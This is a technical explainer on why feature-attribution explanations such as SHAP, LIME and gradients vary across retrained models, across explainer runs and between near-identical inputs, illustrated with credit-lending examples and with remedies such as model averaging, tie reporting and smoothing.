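Further linear steps would gradually even out the weights, but Caraker and colleagues claim that in boosted trees the early lead grows. In simulated data with groups of five equally important features, they measured how much of a group's total score went to its top feature. This share rose steadily as they added trees to a single model, but stayed flat when they averaged separately trained models with the same total number of trees.

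They also compared rankings across 50 repetitions, using rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings. When the correlation between features was 0.9, a single model of about 15,000 trees scored 0.938, compared with 0.958 for an ordinary tuned model. This supports the idea that building trees in sequence makes rankings less stable, and is a good reason not to respond to unstable scores by training a bigger model. But the large model also predicted worse, so overfitting may explain part of the difference.

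The random seed matters only if training uses randomness. Without random sampling of rows and columns, XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, gave the same ranking for all 50 seeds. But changing the training data can still change the ranking. Training on 50 different samples of the breast cancer data, with the seed fixed, produced 45 unstable pairs of features.

### A formula for the imbalance

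Caraker and colleagues derive how far the first feature gets ahead:

$$\frac{\text{score of the first feature}}{\text{score of the other}} = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

This is about 2.8 at $\rho = 0.8$ and 5.3 at $\rho = 0.9$. The formula assumes that the first feature absorbs everything it shares with the second, leaving only a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the second feature's variance for later trees to use. It also assumes that the number of splits on a feature is proportional to its remaining signal, and that its SHAP score is proportional to its number of splits.

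It also assumes that a tree extracts all the signal in a feature. A tree with one split can't do this, because it reduces the feature to two values, "high" and "low". For a normally distributed feature, these keep only $2/\pi$, or 64%, of the variance. The researchers therefore change the formula to $1/(1-\alpha\rho^2)$ and estimate $\alpha$ at about 0.6 for one-split trees, which lowers the ratio at $\rho = 0.8$ from 2.8 to 1.6.

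Even the corrected formula is a rough guide. At a correlation of 0.9, the first feature had 2.0 times as many splits as the others in one-split trees, 1.3 times as many in three-level trees and 1.9 times as many in six-level trees. In six-level trees, the ratio was 1.65 even at a correlation of 0.3, where the original formula predicts 1.10. Something other than correlation must have produced most of that imbalance.

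Lasso can be more extreme, because the ratio is infinite if it keeps one feature of a pair and drops the other. This is generally what happens with near-copies, but lasso often keeps both features when each has information of its own. Caraker and colleagues' claim that it drops one at any positive correlation is therefore too strong.

In a random forest, by contrast, the trees train independently, so the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows.

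### Faithful, stable and complete

The impossibility proof doesn't depend on any of these formulas. It starts from the fact that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. A set of models has the **Rashomon property** if, for any two features in a correlated group, the first scores higher in one model and the second scores higher in another.

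Consider what we might want from a ranking of the features:

- It is **faithful** to a model if it puts income above the debt ratio whenever that model gives income the higher score.
- It is **stable** if it is the same for every model in the set.
- It is **complete** if it has no ties.

Suppose model A scores income higher than the debt ratio, and model B does the reverse. A complete ranking must put one above the other. If it puts income above the debt ratio, a stable ranking keeps that order for both models, so it isn't faithful to model B. If it puts the debt ratio above income, it isn't faithful to model A. No ranking can therefore be complete, stable and faithful at once. The researchers also verified the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

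The proof is short and depends mostly on its assumption, which Caraker and colleagues justify for features that are statistically interchangeable. If a model scores the first feature higher, swapping its two inputs produces an equally accurate model with the scores reversed. If the training method also has no built-in preference between the features, each order should come up half the time.

Real features are seldom interchangeable. Income and credit score in the synthetic data had a correlation of 0.98 but never swapped rank across the 25 models, so a stable, faithful and complete ranking of the two was possible. A developer has to check whether a given pair is interchangeable, and correlations alone are not enough to determine this.

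The theorem also allows the ranking for any one model to be faithful and complete. Stability across models may not matter if the lender never replaces that model, but it does matter if the lender retrains, or if someone reads the ranking as a fact about borrowers in general.

### How often rankings change

To see how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted models on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate above 10%. Fifty-two datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest.

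The researchers consider 68% a lower bound because 20 models are too few to detect many of the unstable pairs. A pair counts as unstable only if at least 3 of the 20 models disagree with the others. A pair with a true disagreement rate of 10% has only a 32% chance of meeting that threshold, and at a rate of 15% the chance is still only about 60%.

The survey can also wrongly classify a dataset as unstable. A stable pair with a true flip rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of exceeding the threshold by luck, and one such pair is enough to make the whole dataset count as unstable. With 50 independent pairs like this, the chance of at least one false alarm is 98%. Real pairs aren't independent, but false alarms could explain part of the rise in instability with the number of features. The survey is good evidence that flips are common somewhere in a ranking, but it doesn't show how often they affect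 the features people act on.

Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, looked at the top of the ranking separately. They trained models to predict whether a shipment of medical supplies went by air or by land and sea, using 5,964 shipments and 47 features, mostly yes-or-no columns for countries and products. They retrained each type of model 20 times, each time on a new split of the data, giving 190 pairs of rankings to compare per type.

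They compared the full rankings using rank correlation and the top five features using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Two five-feature lists with four features in common score 4/6, or 0.67.

| Model | Agreement over all 47 features | Agreement on the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.76–0.79 | 0.80 |
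| Random forest | 0.76–0.79 | 0.76 |

Logistic regression had the most stable full ranking, at 0.917. The tree models' full rankings were less stable because dozens of nearly irrelevant features kept changing places at the bottom, but their top fives were the most stable. A small neural network scored only 0.38 for the stability of its top five. A developer who looked only at the full ranking would have wrongly concluded that logistic regression had the most stable top features.

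Agreement between different types of model was much weaker. Their full rankings, averaged over the 20 runs, had correlations of 0.83 to 0.98, but the average similarity of their top fives was 0.44, about the score for two lists that share three of their five features. The models' accuracies differed by less than four percentage points.

The explanations seem to disagree because the models rely on different features, not because the explanations are wrong. Replacing a model's top five SHAP features with their average values changed its predicted probabilities by 18.3 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for five random features. Balfaqih and Arief suggest acting on features that lead in every candidate model and treating the others as hypotheses to check.

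The study can't separate the causes of the variation within each type of model, because each run also used a new sample of 100 shipments for its explanations. In Caraker and colleagues' breast cancer data, using the same test cases for every model reduced unstable pairs from 162 to 102. Scores can vary even when the model stays the same.

### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues' remedy, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), trains many models independently, computes SHAP scores for each and averages the scores. If income ranks higher in half the models and the debt ratio ranks higher in the other half, their averages will be close, and the developer reports a tie, giving up completeness for stability.

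The full version described in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* trains 200 models with varied settings. Each tree can use only 10% to 50% of the features, which forces different models to use different members of a correlated group. The software discards models that predict clearly worse than the best one, then selects up to 30 that use the features as differently as possible.

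The table shows the average rank correlation between repeated runs of each procedure. "Seed averaging" means training 30 models with the same settings and different seeds, then averaging their scores.

| Data | Best single model | Seed averaging | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, linear, correlation 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Simulated, nonlinear, correlation 0.9 | 0.811 | 0.857 | 0.887 |
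| Breast cancer | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductors | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| California house prices | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

The breast cancer data has 21 pairs of features with correlations above 0.9, including the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei. The gain is very large on this data, but too small to distinguish from chance on house prices. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the single model, which was the best of 30 with different settings, so repeated runs could differ in their settings as well as their seed. Seed averaging gives most of the improvement and takes only a few lines of code, so it seems a sensible first choice.

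To decide which features to report as tied, a developer can test each correlated pair. For every model, subtract the debt ratio's score from the income score. If the differences have an average of $\bar d$ and a standard deviation of $s$ across $M$ models, the test statistic is

$$Z = \frac{|\bar d|}{s/\sqrt{M}}.$$

Suppose 25 models give an average difference of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.10. Then $Z = 1$, below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the developer reports a tie. If the average difference were 0.06, $Z$ would be 3 and income would rank first.

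A $Z$ of 3 shows that income leads on average, but the next model could still put the debt ratio first. If the differences are normally distributed with this average and spread, the probability of that is $\Phi(-0.06/0.10)$, or 27%, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Caraker and colleagues treat single-model rankings as reliable when $Z$ is above 1.96, but their own formula for the flip rate, which I used here, doesn't support that.

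The same reasoning gives the number of models needed. Let $\Delta$ be the true average difference and $\sigma$ the true standard deviation. The average over $M$ models has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$, so it has the wrong sign with a probability of $\Phi(-\Delta\sqrt{M}/\sigma)$. To keep this below 5%, $\Delta\sqrt{M}/\sigma$ must be at least 1.645, and squaring gives

$$M \geq 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

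With $\sigma = 0.10$, getting a reliable order takes 8 models when $\Delta$ is 0.06 and 68 when $\Delta$ is 0.02. If the features are interchangeable, $\Delta$ is zero and no number of models will produce a reliable order, so a tie is the correct answer.

The researchers suggest estimating $\Delta$ and $\sigma$ from five pilot models, which can give only rough estimates, and recommend at least 25 models for DASH, but that isn't always enough. For the closest pair of features in the breast cancer data, averages over 25 models still ranked the two differently 30% of the time, and the formula gives a requirement of about 120 models. The paper reports no flips with 50 models, but the experiment had only 50 models in total, so every average of 50 presumably used the same ones.

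### What the average leaves out

A DASH score describes how models of a certain kind tend to use a feature, but the lender makes decisions with one particular model. If that model doesn't use the debt ratio, DASH may still give the debt ratio half the attribution, and a rejected applicant who pays off some debt in response to the letter would get the same prediction.

For debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting both the average and the model's own SHAP scores, with a warning that the model's own scores can be unstable. Their other paper presents DASH as an audit tool that runs alongside the deployed model, and both rankings are recorded.

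The lender could also close the gap by basing decisions on the average raw output of 25 models. SHAP values add up across models, so the average of the 25 models' SHAP values would exactly explain the combined system, provided the background data is the same. The developer must average the signed values before taking absolute values. The lender would have to run all 25 models for every application.

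Other remedies change the inputs or the training method:

- **Dropping one feature** removes the competition between the two. It may also remove useful information, and the remaining feature takes over the shared signal, as in the hospital models. The chart becomes more stable partly because it can no longer show what the missing feature would have contributed.
- **Merging features** works well when they measure nearly the same thing, such as credit card bills from consecutive months. Income and the debt ratio have no natural average. Since the ratio already contains income, replacing it with the amount of debt might reduce the overlap. Automatic methods such as principal component analysis create uncorrelated inputs, but these are mixtures that are hard to explain to an applicant.
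- **Ridge regression** penalises the sum of squared weights in a linear model. If two near-copies need a total weight of 2, putting it all on one costs $2^2 = 4$, while splitting it costs $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$, so training shares the weight. Lasso penalises absolute weights, which cost 2 either way. Elastic net combines both penalties.

Ridge regression is a good choice when a linear model is accurate enough, because it splits credit fairly evenly between correlated features without an ensemble. The similar-looking setting in boosted-tree software penalises the size of each tree's outputs and doesn't spread credit between correlated features.

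### Audits for proxy discrimination

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a lender's model uses postcode as a proxy for race. Postcode is correlated with income, and the auditor checks which one SHAP ranks higher. Caraker and colleagues show that if the two features are equally important on average, a single training run is equally likely to rank either one higher. Two auditors who each retrain the model would then reach opposite conclusions half the time. Conditional Shapley values have the same problem when the features are interchangeable.

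A lender could exploit the instability by training several models and submitting the one with the least suspicious chart. If each of five models has an even chance of ranking postcode below income, there is a 97% chance that at least one does. An auditor should therefore ask how many models the lender trained and how it chose among them.

The paper concludes that SHAP-based audits for proxies are unreliable when features are correlated, which is true of audits that depend on which feature ranks higher. Rank is a poor criterion in any case, because a model can rely heavily on postcode even when postcode ranks second. An auditor with access to the deployed model can instead run an intervention test on postcode. The result applies to the model used to assess applicants, whichever seed produced it.

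To learn about the lender's training method in general, the auditor needs several retrained models and should report the size of the postcode's score in each. The auditor could also compare average outputs across racial groups, if data on race is available. Models that make nearly the same predictions will have nearly the same group averages, even if one attributes more to postcode and another more to income.

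## Loan applicants whose explanations change between runs or between near-identical inputs

Most general-purpose SHAP software relies on random sampling, so a lender can run it twice on the same rejected applicant and the same unchanged model and get different lists of reasons. Two applicants with almost identical details can also get different lists, even when the method involves no sampling. Differences between runs are noise, but differences between similar applicants may be either noise or an accurate description of the model. A developer should therefore find the cause before trying to make the explanations more stable.

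### Two runs for one applicant

German Credit is a public dataset of about 1,000 bank customers, each labeled a good or bad credit risk. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, trained an FT-Transformer (a neural network for tables) on it and explained its predictions with Kernel SHAP, a widely used sampling method. The network gave applicant 187 a 94% probability of being a bad risk. In one run, the top three reasons were the loan amount, the number of existing credits and the length of the loan. In another, they were savings, the checking account and credit history.

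The researchers ran the software five times for this applicant.

| Feature | Range of scores | Range of ranks | Runs with the feature in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 |
| Loan amount | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 |
| Length of loan | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 |
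| Existing credits | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 |

No two runs had the same top three. None of the scores is large relative to the prediction of 0.94, so fairly small errors reordered the list. Applicant 187 is an unusually bad case. For the median applicant in the test data, three features each made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

### Separating the model's randomness from the explainer's

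Kernel SHAP has two sources of randomness. It fills in absent features with values from background rows, and Hwang and colleagues used 100 random rows, a common choice in SHAP tutorials. It also samples subsets of features when there are too many subsets to run them all. German Credit has 16 features, so there are 65,536 subsets, and the software ran at most 1,024 of them. Training a neural network is also random, so a lender that retrains its model before running Kernel SHAP again can't tell whether a change in the explanation came from the training or from Kernel SHAP.

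The researchers used two seeds to separate these sources of variation. A seed is a number that starts a random-number generator, and reusing it reproduces the same random choices. One seed controlled training and the other controlled the choice of background rows. Explaining the same model with five background seeds measures variation from the explainer, and retraining the model five times with the background seed fixed measures variation from the model. Each test gives five explanations per applicant, which make ten pairs to compare.

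The background seed doesn't control which subsets Kernel SHAP samples, so the explainer's variation on German Credit comes from both the choice of background data and the subset sampling. The other three datasets have only 8 or 10 features, so the software could evaluate every subset. The researchers also didn't test every combination of training seed and background seed, so the protocol can't show whether the effect of one seed depends on the other.

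### How to measure disagreement between two explanations

Hwang and colleagues compared each pair of explanations in three ways. The simplest is the Euclidean distance between the two lists of scores, $\lVert \phi - \phi' \rVert_2$. The second is the Jaccard distance between the two sets of top three features, which is 1 minus their Jaccard similarity. It equals 0 if the sets match, 0.5 if one feature differs, 0.8 if two differ and 1 if all three do. The third is rank-biased overlap, which compares the top feature in each list, then the top two, and so on, giving more weight to the early ranks.

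A distance means little without something to compare it with, so the researchers worked out how far apart two partly random explanations would be. For scores, they imagined dividing a total credit of $T = 0.4$ among the features at random, with 60% to 80% of it going on average to about a third of them. If feature $i$ gets an average share $m_i$ of the credit, the expected squared distance between two such explanations is

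$$\frac{2T^2\,\big(1 - \sum_i m_i^2\big)}{1 + \kappa},$$

where a larger $\kappa$ means less scatter. For rankings, they imagined two random variations on the same underlying order, in which a ranking with $m$ pairs of features out of order has a probability proportional to $q^m$. They tried a range of values for the leading features' share, for $\kappa$ and for $q$, and used the lowest resulting distance as the threshold.

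The researchers chose the settings partly to match the variation they had already observed, so these thresholds aren't significance tests, and a distance above the threshold doesn't prove anything by itself. The threshold hardly matters for the top threes. It is about 0.3 for German Credit, and any change in the top three gives a distance of at least 0.5, so the reported percentages are how often the top threes differ.

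The distance between scores reflected almost none of this disagreement. With 16 features, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.13. If all six features in the table above moved across their full ranges at once, the distance would be about 0.14, barely over the threshold, even though the list of reasons would change completely. A developer who monitored only this distance would probably conclude that the explanations were stable.

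### How often the reasons changed

The table gives the percentage of pairs of runs in which the top three features differed. It covers the FT-Transformer, which had the highest rates of the five model types. The runs explained the same model, and only the explainer's random choices changed.

| Dataset | People | Features | Pairs with different top threes |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% |
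| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% |

Many of these changes could be harmless swaps between third and fourth place. The leading feature differed in only 4% of pairs on German Credit and 6% on Diabetes. On Give Me Some Credit, where the task is to predict serious late payment, it differed in 43% of pairs, and the five runs did not all agree on the leading feature for two thirds of the people in the test set.

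On German Credit and Diabetes, retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than rerunning the explainer did, possibly because networks trained on a few hundred rows differ more from each other. The reverse was true on the two larger datasets. Retraining can also swap the ranks of correlated features. A lender with a single deployed model can ignore the effects of retraining when it explains a past decision, but it still has to deal with random variation between runs of the explainer.

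Hwang and colleagues also tested compress then explain (CTE), which selects background rows that represent the whole dataset better than a random sample. On Give Me Some Credit, it reduced the share of pairs with different leading features from 43% to 32%. Disagreement was worse in a medical dataset with 278 features, where the top three features differed in 78% to 84% of pairs.

Confident predictions can also have unstable explanations. The researchers compared predictions above 90% or below 10% with those between 40% and 60%. The uncertain predictions generally had less stable explanations, but for several models on Give Me Some Credit, explanations of the confident predictions were just as unstable or more so. Only 6.7% of the people in that dataset fell seriously behind on payments, so most confident predictions there are probably close to the average. If someone has a predicted risk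 of 3% and the average is 7%, the ten SHAP scores must add up to −0.04, which can leave very small gaps between them. The researchers suggest that small gaps cause the instability, but they didn't test whether the gaps are small because late payment is rare.

### Why a K-Means background looks stable

A common way to get steadier scores is to summarise the background data with K-Means, which groups similar rows and replaces each group with its centre. The centres are nearly the same every time, so the explanations barely change between runs. But the software then compares the applicant with the centres, which are a different population from the original rows.

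Suppose a model adds 30 points of risk if debt payments take more than half of a person's income, and 25 points if the person has ever missed a payment. An applicant gets both penalties. Among the background rows, 40% have high debt payments and 10% have a missed payment. Because the model adds the penalties, each SHAP score is the applicant's penalty minus the average penalty across the background rows, which gives 30 − 12 = 18 for debt and 25 − 2.5 = 22.5 for missed payments.

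Replacing the background with a single typical row that has moderate debt and no missed payments makes both average penalties zero. The scores become 30 and 25, so debt ranks first, and repeated runs give the same answer. A real K-Means background would have perhaps 100 centres, which reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it.

Hwang and colleagues compared explanations with a reference that used the full training data as background. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the reference in 89% of explanations that used a K-Means background, compared with 6% for random rows and 16% for CTE. The comparison is less reliable for neural networks because some of the reference runs seem to have used a slightly different model output.

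The K-Means scores are not necessarily wrong, since every attribution depends on a choice of comparison. But a developer who wants to compare an applicant with the lender's actual customers should prefer a noisy estimate of that comparison to the steadier K-Means scores, which are based on a different one.

### Two nearly identical inputs

The standard measure of how much an explanation changes between similar inputs dates from 2018. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the change in the attribution by the change in the input and look for the worst case nearby:

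$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\lVert x' - x\rVert \le \varepsilon} \frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x')\rVert_2}{\lVert x - x'\rVert_2}.$$

The local Lipschitz ratio divides the change in an explanation by the change in the input. A function is Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. For pixels and other continuous inputs, an optimiser searches within distance $\varepsilon$ for the neighbour with the largest ratio. Small changes make no sense for categories, so the researchers compared only cases already in the test set. No particular value counts as good, so they used the ratio to compare methods.

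In one example, an image classifier identified a dog as a bull mastiff with a probability of 0.7308. After a change to the picture that people could hardly see, the probability was 0.7307, but the gradient heatmap looked completely different. Adding a little noise to handwritten digits also changed the heatmaps a lot, especially with LIME, although the classifier's confidence hardly changed.

*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) looks at COMPAS, the system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. It compares the explanations for two people whose records differed only in whether they were African American. A network trained without a stability penalty gave inconsistent explanations for the two, while one trained with the penalty gave similar ones.

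High ratios for LIME and SHAP in these studies are partly due to sampling noise. The second paper used 100 samples per explanation. If rerunning the software on one input moves the scores by 0.02, two inputs that are 0.01 apart will have a ratio of about 2 even if the model treats them identically. Searching for the neighbour with the highest ratio adds to the problem, because it favours neighbours whose scores differ most by chance. The bull mastiff example doesn't have this problem, since a plain gradient involves no sampling.

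### A model for which the change is real

Suppose two credit bureaus each give an applicant a risk score, and a cautious lender uses the higher one:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2).$$

Anna's scores are 1.01 and 1.00, while Ben's are 1.00 and 1.01.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Shapley values from a baseline of zero | (0.51, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.51) |

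For Anna, the output follows the first bureau's score, so the gradient is 1 for that score and 0 for the other. For Ben, the two values are swapped. The gradients are $\sqrt2$ apart and the inputs are $0.01\sqrt2$ apart, so the ratio is 100. If the bureaus' scores differed by 0.001 instead, the ratio would be 1,000.

Anna's Shapley values are averages over the two orders in which the scores can be added. If the first bureau's score comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1.01, and the second adds nothing. If the second comes first, it raises the output to 1.00, and the first adds 0.01. The averages are 0.51 for the first bureau's score and 0.50 for the second's. Ben's values are 0.50 and 0.51, so the ratio is 1.

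By this measure the gradient is a hundred times less stable, but its instability accurately reflects the model. Lowering Anna's first score by 0.01 reduces her risk to 1.00, while lowering her second score does nothing. The same test gives the opposite result for Ben. If each of them has time to dispute only one bureau's record, they should choose different bureaus, and the gradient identifies the right one for each.

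The Shapley values change only slightly, but enough to reverse their order. A letter that gave only the top reason would name different bureaus for Anna and Ben, so a small ratio doesn't guarantee a stable list of reasons.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that an explanation for debugging should probably include everything that influences the output, even erratic influences, while an explanation meant to teach us about the world should leave the erratic ones out. That seems right, and it means a developer has less reason than a scientist to demand stable explanations.

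### What a smooth model guarantees

Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, proved that SHAP explanations of a smooth model can't change too fast. They call a model probabilistically Lipschitz if, for pairs of inputs no more than $r$ apart,

$$P\big(|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert\big) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

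In other words, the output seldom changes by more than $L$ times the distance between the inputs. With $d$ features and ordinary distance, the theorem then gives

$$P\big(\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x')\rVert \le 2\sqrt{d}\,L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert\big) \ge 1 - \beta.$$

The proof uses the fact that a Shapley value is an average of differences between model outputs with and without the feature. Moving from $x$ to $x'$ changes each output by at most $L$ times the distance, so their difference changes by at most twice that. Combining $d$ features multiplies the bound by $\sqrt d$. The probability can be lower than for the model itself ($\beta \ge \alpha$) because SHAP also runs the model on artificial inputs with some features blanked out, where the model may be less smooth.

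The lender's model has $L = 1$ and two features, so the theorem limits the ratio to $2\sqrt2 \approx 2.8$. The actual ratio for Anna and Ben is 1, and with 16 features the limit would be $8L$, so the guarantee can be loose. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, and this example shows that it couldn't, because limiting how fast the output changes doesn't limit how fast the slope changes.

Khan and colleagues trained the same four-layer network with a strong, a weak or no constraint on $L$. Stronger constraints made the explanations of neighbouring inputs more similar for SHAP and two other methods that work by removing features.

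### What counts as a similar input

All of this assumes that numerically or visually similar inputs should have similar explanations. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that such inputs may be very different to the model. In one test, they added random noise of up to 0.05 to each pixel of a picture, and the model misclassified about half of the copies. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85%. If the model's answer changes, a faithful explanation should change too, and it would be a mistake to blame the attribution method.

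They therefore count $x'$ as similar to $x$ only if the model's raw score for the predicted class, $F_y$, is also similar:

$$|F_y(x) - F_y(x')| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert x - x'\rVert_2 \le \rho.$$

One way to measure stability is to train a generative network to produce near-identical inputs and calculate how much the attributions change on average. This measure ranked attribution methods in the same order for well-trained and badly trained models, while an older measure ranked them differently for the two. Earlier, *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) compared the change in an explanation with the change in the model's outputs or internal values. It tested seven methods on datasets that included German Credit and COMPAS.

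The objection is strong whenever the outputs differ. If the lender's model has a cut-off at an income of €30,000, applicants one euro apart on either side of it may need different explanations. But checking the outputs doesn't resolve Anna and Ben's case. Their inputs are close and their outputs are identical, so the new definition counts them as similar. It still penalises the gradient for correctly giving them different explanations, because it ignores that a model can produce the same output for different reasons.

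### Averaging over neighbours

If a developer decides that an explanation changes too sharply, the simplest remedy is to average it over nearby inputs. SmoothGrad does this with gradients:

$$\mathrm{SG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathcal N(x,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big[\nabla f(a)\big].$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each copy of the input. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves that with enough copies, the result equals the slopes of a linear model fitted to $f$ on the same noisy inputs. Fitting that linear model is a simplified version of LIME, so LIME also smooths. The paper also shows that explanations become steadier with wider noise and less steady when the model has steep gradients.

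For Anna, the averaged gradient for the first bureau is the probability that the first score is still higher after adding noise. With $\sigma = 0.1$, her attribution becomes about (0.53, 0.47) and Ben's about (0.47, 0.53). The ratio drops from 100 to 5.6. The new attributions correctly show that both bureaus matter for people like Anna and Ben, but no longer show clearly which record Anna should dispute.

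In tests on images, Kiourti and colleagues found that SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but the least faithful. Their faithfulness test blanks out sets of pixels and checks whether the output falls more for sets with higher scores. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) tested six methods by revealing the highest-scoring pixels first and recording how quickly the model became confident. SmoothGrad came last for all six models in their main comparison.

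Their own method, ERIG, smooths in a different way. Like integrated gradients, it follows a path from a baseline to the image. At each step it divides the change in output among the pixels using the weights

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)},$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for pixel $i$. A large $\tau$ makes the weights nearly equal, so a sudden spike in one gradient has little effect. In the test that reveals pixels, ERIG matched or beat the strongest existing methods for most models.

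ERIG's gain in stability is harder to judge, because spreading credit evenly over all the pixels makes every score tiny, and so the changes are tiny too. For one network, a small change to the image moved ERIG's scores about 8,000 times less than those of integrated gradients. When the change was divided by the size of the scores, the improvement was 28-fold, which is still large. If $\tau$ were extremely high, every pixel would get the same score, and the explanation would be almost perfectly stable but contain no information about which pixels matter. Myana and colleagues warn that stability alone doesn't make an explanation faithful.

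### Diagnosing an unstable explanation

It is best to check the causes in order, starting with the cheapest test.

| Test | Result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun on the same input | The reasons change | Use more background rows and subsets |
| Enlarge the sample or compute exactly | Some features stay too close to rank | Report intervals or ties |
| Try another explainer | Only local slopes change sharply | Average over neighbours, if a regional summary is enough |
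| Change the features directly | The model itself behaves erratically | Train a smoother model or fix the data |

The developer should **rerun the explainer** several times, changing the seed and redrawing the background rows each time. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran each method 50 times per case, checked how much the features' score distributions overlapped, and reported how far down the ranking the features remained clearly separate. On two of their four datasets, SHAP gave identical scores in every run, to within rounding. However, they appear to have kept the background rows fixed, and repeating a run with the same rows can't show how much the choice of rows affects the scores.

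**A larger background sample can reduce disagreement.** On Give Me Some Credit, Hwang and colleagues reduced disagreement about the top three features from 49% of pairs to 19% by increasing the background from 100 rows to 1,600. On Diabetes, disagreement disappeared when they used all 313 training rows. On German Credit, 9% to 13% of pairs still disagreed when the background included every training row, because the software was sampling subsets. Explaining 9,000 people with 100 rows took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or about 10 seconds each. If the time grows in proportion, 1,600 rows would take under three minutes per person, which seems acceptable for a rejection letter. For tree models, specialised software can avoid sampling subsets.

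A developer can also test whether the sample is already large enough. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, provide tests for the order of the top features. If all the scores have the same standard error $s$, their test for first place reduces to a comparison with the runner-up:

$$p = 2\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat\phi_1 - \hat\phi_2}{\sqrt2\,s}\right)\right],$$

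where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the loan amount scores 0.060 and savings 0.050, with a standard error of 0.008. Then $p$ is about 0.38, so the order could easily be chance. Roughly five times as many samples would bring $p$ down to 0.05 if the gap stayed the same. It isn't valid to keep sampling and stop as soon as this test succeeds, because repeated testing gives chance more opportunities. Goldwasser and Hooker therefore use a different test for software that samples until the top features are clear.

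If two features' scores remain too close to rank, the report should call them tied. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) suggests grouping features into tiers, such as loan amount and savings together above credit history. It deals with uncertainty in a tree model's output values rather than in sampling, and notes that one feature may always score higher than another even if their intervals overlap. For example, if one score could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.06 and the other from 0.03 to 0.05, the first may still always be higher because the same change in the tree can move both scores together. It is therefore better to calculate an interval for the difference between the scores.

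**Trying another explainer** can help find the cause. If a gradient flips between two similar applicants while exact Shapley values barely move, the model probably has a kink between them, like the lender's maximum. LIME is a poor choice for this check. Its standard form for tables sorts numbers into bins, so two applicants on either side of a bin's edge can get completely different explanations however smooth the model is, as Khan and colleagues note. LIME also tends to be noisier than SHAP. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), its scores varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between repeats. SHAP responded more strongly when the researchers grouped a numerical feature such as age into ranges, but they note that this may be partly by definition, since SHAP scores must account for every change in the output.

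The developer can change each suspected feature for both applicants and run the model on a series of inputs between the two. If the outputs change as the two explanations imply, the explanations are right. For example, a lender that deliberately uses the higher of two bureau scores has nothing to fix and can report both bureaus. If the output changes erratically for no good reason, more training data or a smoother model may help.

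Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's self-explaining network is one way to get a smoother model. In its simplest form it computes $f(x) = \theta(x)^{\top} x$, a linear model whose coefficients can vary between cases, and training adds the penalty $\lambda \lVert \nabla f(x) - \theta(x)\rVert$. The penalty is small only if the coefficients match the true slopes, which forces them to change slowly. On handwritten digits, the strongest penalty they tried reduced accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.7%. But a retrained network is a new model, so its explanations don't apply to decisions the old one made.

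Smoothing the explanation without changing the model is riskier, because it can hide a real fault. Suppose a model's predicted risk drops by 30 percentage points between incomes of €29,999 and €30,000 and is flat everywhere else. If the developer averages the slope over noise with a standard deviation of €5,000, applicants near the cut-off get almost the same explanation, in which each extra €1,000 appears to lower the risk by about 2.4 points. The developer could then miss the cut-off, which the unstable explanation would have revealed.

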